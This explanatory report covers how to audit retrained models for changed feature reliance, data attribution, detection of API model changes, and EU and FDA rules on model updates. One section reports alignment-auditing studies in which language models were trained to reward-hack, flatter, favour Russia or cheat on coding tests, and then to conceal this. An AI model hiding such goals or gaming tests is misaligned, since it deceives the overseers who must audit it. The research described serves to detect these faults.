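Suppose moving the time stamp changes the average score by 0.02 in the February version and 0.09 in the March version. To compare this difference with retraining noise, the auditor trains five new models on each month's data. The effects are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for the February data, and 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.11 for the March data. If the data made no difference, all 252 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only one puts the five largest effects in the March group, so the chance of this result would be about 0.4%.

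If the two sets of effects had overlapped heavily, the auditor could not have attributed the change to the new data. An update may also change the feature code or the training settings, so the auditor should train some models with the March data and everything else from February.

If changing the time stamp has no effect, the March version may still rely on the file's age, because it may infer the age from the linker version or the imports when the time stamp is misleading. These clues may be redundant, like the bytes in the VPN detector, so the auditor should also change the time stamp, linker version and imports together. Editing the linker version is easy, but replacing an imported function may break the program, so the auditor may have to edit the function's entry in the feature vector instead. An auditor with access to both versions' weights could also use a crosscoder to look for other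 features to test.

The auditor also needs to know whether the procedure would have found a real change. A colleague can plant one by taking February's training data, giving most of the malware a recent time stamp and most of the benign files an old one, and training a detector on the result. The auditor then tests a mixture of planted and ordinary retrained versions without knowing which is which. The ordinary ones show how often the procedure raises false alarms. Even if the auditor finds ten out of ten planted changes, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, since a procedure with that rate would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Planting weaker links between time stamp and label shows how small a change the procedure can find.

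Finally, an auditor from outside the company should repeat the work and be free to add new test files and edits. The developer chooses the original files, the edits and the number of models, and a poor choice of any of these can hide a dependence.

### How often do auditors find what someone planted?

In one such trial, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it. Techniques in the study included having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. In a different trial, models' outputs alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

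Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the trial once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

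They planted each behaviour by training a model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess to the behaviour, either on rewritten answers that revealed nothing or with a method that also penalised the original confessions. This gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

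The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, in most of the 13 tool configurations, use one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target in each configuration.

| What the agent could use | Success rate over all 56 models |
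|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

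The three best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Text completion with help from a second model succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. It helped much less on models trained on conversations. When those models had also received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

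Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in individual cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it could also see the active latents, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of governments. It found it in 15 runs when it used text completion with a second model's help.

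An agent can also miss the right answer even when a tool gives it the right evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other runs, the agent barely used its tools, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering made the audits worse because models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

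A stronger investigator may achieve higher rates, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve. But the scoring is generous, since an agent can succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong, and it does not measure how often an auditor would flag an unaltered model. The behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces. Unlike the agent, the detector's auditor starts with a specific question and has the earlier version for comparison. An auditor who asked only "did anything change in March?" would have a task closer to the agent's.

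### Which training files are responsible?

If the March data caused the change, the developer will want to know which files to remove. The most direct method is to retrain without some of the files. If the developer has an obvious group to suspect, such as a batch of 20,000 old benign files from a new source, this takes only a few training runs with the batch and a few without. Testing each of a million files separately would take at least a million runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as usually infeasible and recommends influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without retraining.

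Let q be the quantity the auditor wants to explain. Here it should be the effect of the time stamp, meaning the average score with a 2026 time stamp minus the average score with a 2016 one. If the detector has n training files, the estimated change in q from removing file z is

Δq ≈ (1/n) ∇q · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the training loss on z, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and all derivatives are with respect to the weights. The formula estimates how the weights would shift without z, and then how this shift would change q.

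An auditor can't rely on adding up the estimates for individual files to find the effect of removing a whole batch. Suppose a model with one weight is trained on 20 malicious and 80 benign files by minimising half the squared error, and learns to output the share of malware, 0.20. For removing one malicious file, the formula gives a change of −0.0080, close to the true change of −0.0081. The estimates for all 20 malicious files add up to −0.16, but training without those files would give an output of 0, a change of −0.20.

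The errors can be much larger in deep networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions and two other popular methods, TracIn and TRAK, gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

Retraining noise makes the idea of a file's influence ambiguous. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should predict how a dataset affects the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. The paper reports training examples that changed this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. For instance, the time stamp's effect might be about 0.05 in every run without a certain batch, but 0 in half of the runs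 with the batch and 0.10 in the other half. An auditor who compared only averages would conclude that the batch had no influence, although it affects how easily a given month's detector can be fooled.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) tries to replace a single attribution score with a range guaranteed to hold for every training distribution within a chosen distance of the real one. The guarantee therefore covers changes in the data, not in the random seed. The paper reports that the obvious extension to deep networks fails badly because small disturbances can greatly alter the estimates.

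Some alternatives trace an example's influence throughout training, so the developer would also have to keep intermediate checkpoints. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists these methods and warns that researchers rarely consider participants who manipulate the scores. Such manipulation is a practical concern for malware detectors because attackers write some of the training files. Influence scores are best used to identify suspect examples, which the developer can then test by retraining the model without them.

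### Detecting a change from outside

Many customers have no checkpoints or training data. They send files or prompts to a provider's service, and the provider can replace the model without telling them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting a change as a hypothesis test that starts by assuming the weights are the same. It covers changes such as fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and new system prompts (the provider's standing instructions to the model). *You've Changed* (2025) also looks for changes in language models' outputs, and aims to avoid the expense of repeatedly running full benchmarks.

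A customer of a malware detection service can submit the same files every week and save the results. If an unchanged service always gives the same file the same score, any difference proves that something changed, whether the weights, the feature code or another part of the service. If the service returns only verdicts, the customer may need many files to detect an update. When an update changes the verdict on 1% of similar files, 300 files give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. When it changes only 0.1%, the customer needs about 3,000 files for the same chance.

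Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the customer has to compare how often each version gives a particular answer. Suppose a model begins its answer to a prompt with "yes" 50% of the time before an update and 55% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level, the customer would need about 1,560 queries to each version. This is why *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* treats the cost of queries as part of the problem and analyses only the first token of each answer.

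A customer can also test whether the detector relies on the time stamp by submitting each file with two different time stamps, using the kind of repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The customer has to start before March, because the February version won't be available after the update. These queries could show that the service responds more strongly to the time stamp after the update than before. But because the customer can't retrain the detector, they can't tell whether new data caused the change or whether another seed would have done the same.

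### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary malware detector is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the Act still shows what regulators expect from developers whose models change.

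An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Most systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change.

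The table below follows the amended text of the AI Act as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last column compares each duty with the audit's definition of reliance.

| Article | What it requires | Does it require evidence about reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Controls on the data's origin, labelling, biases and gaps | No, although these controls could uncover shortcuts |
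| 11, technical documentation | Up-to-date documents that demonstrate compliance | Not explicitly |
| 12, logging | Automatic records of events relevant to risks and substantial modifications | No |
| 13, instructions for use | Expected accuracy, known limitations, planned changes and, where applicable, information that helps explain outputs | Not explicitly, and an attribution score might be enough |
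| 15, accuracy and robustness | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's life | Not explicitly, but a robustness test could provide it |

None of these articles explicitly requires the developer to keep old checkpoints or to compare two versions by changing one feature. Article 17 requires written procedures for managing modifications and retaining data, which could include both. The EU's AI Office can also order companies to retain data and documents needed to assess compliance for the AI systems it supervises directly, but such an order would not help if the developer had already deleted the February checkpoint.

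A system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's high-risk requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so it is unclear whether a developer who retrains a model by hand each month could use this exception. The developer could still argue that the retraining was planned in the initial assessment.

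CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, discusses a similar case in which a company retrains its applicant-ranking system on the latest twelve months of job applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE considers this borderline and calls for official guidance. It suggests asking whether a change significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. If the retrained model relied on a different feature, that could matter under the last three criteria even if accuracy stayed the same, but the provider would have to look for the change.

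Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a new assessment does not have to repeat tests of aspects that a modification did not affect. A provider who can show that an update did not change how the detector uses certain features therefore has a better argument for reusing earlier tests.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, suits security software better. According to CERRE, the Act's definition of substantial modification has the same structure, and one question in the draft guidance is whether an update enables new attack scenarios. An update that lets malware evade a detector by changing a time stamp seems to be an example. The developer might need to test what the detector relies on to discover this, but the definition depends on the risk rather than on any particular kind of test.

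### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for updates in advance. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to device functions that use AI. The plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact, as Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, manufacturers can then make covered updates without submitting a new marketing application for each one.

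Those three parts do not specifically include evidence of what the model relies on. A model that relies on the hospital's metal token to read X-rays could pass a validation plan based only on accuracy, provided the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images. The plan would be a convenient place to require evidence about reliance. It could name the features that should not affect the output, limit how much changing each one may alter the score, and require the manufacturer to repeat the test on a fixed set of images before every update.
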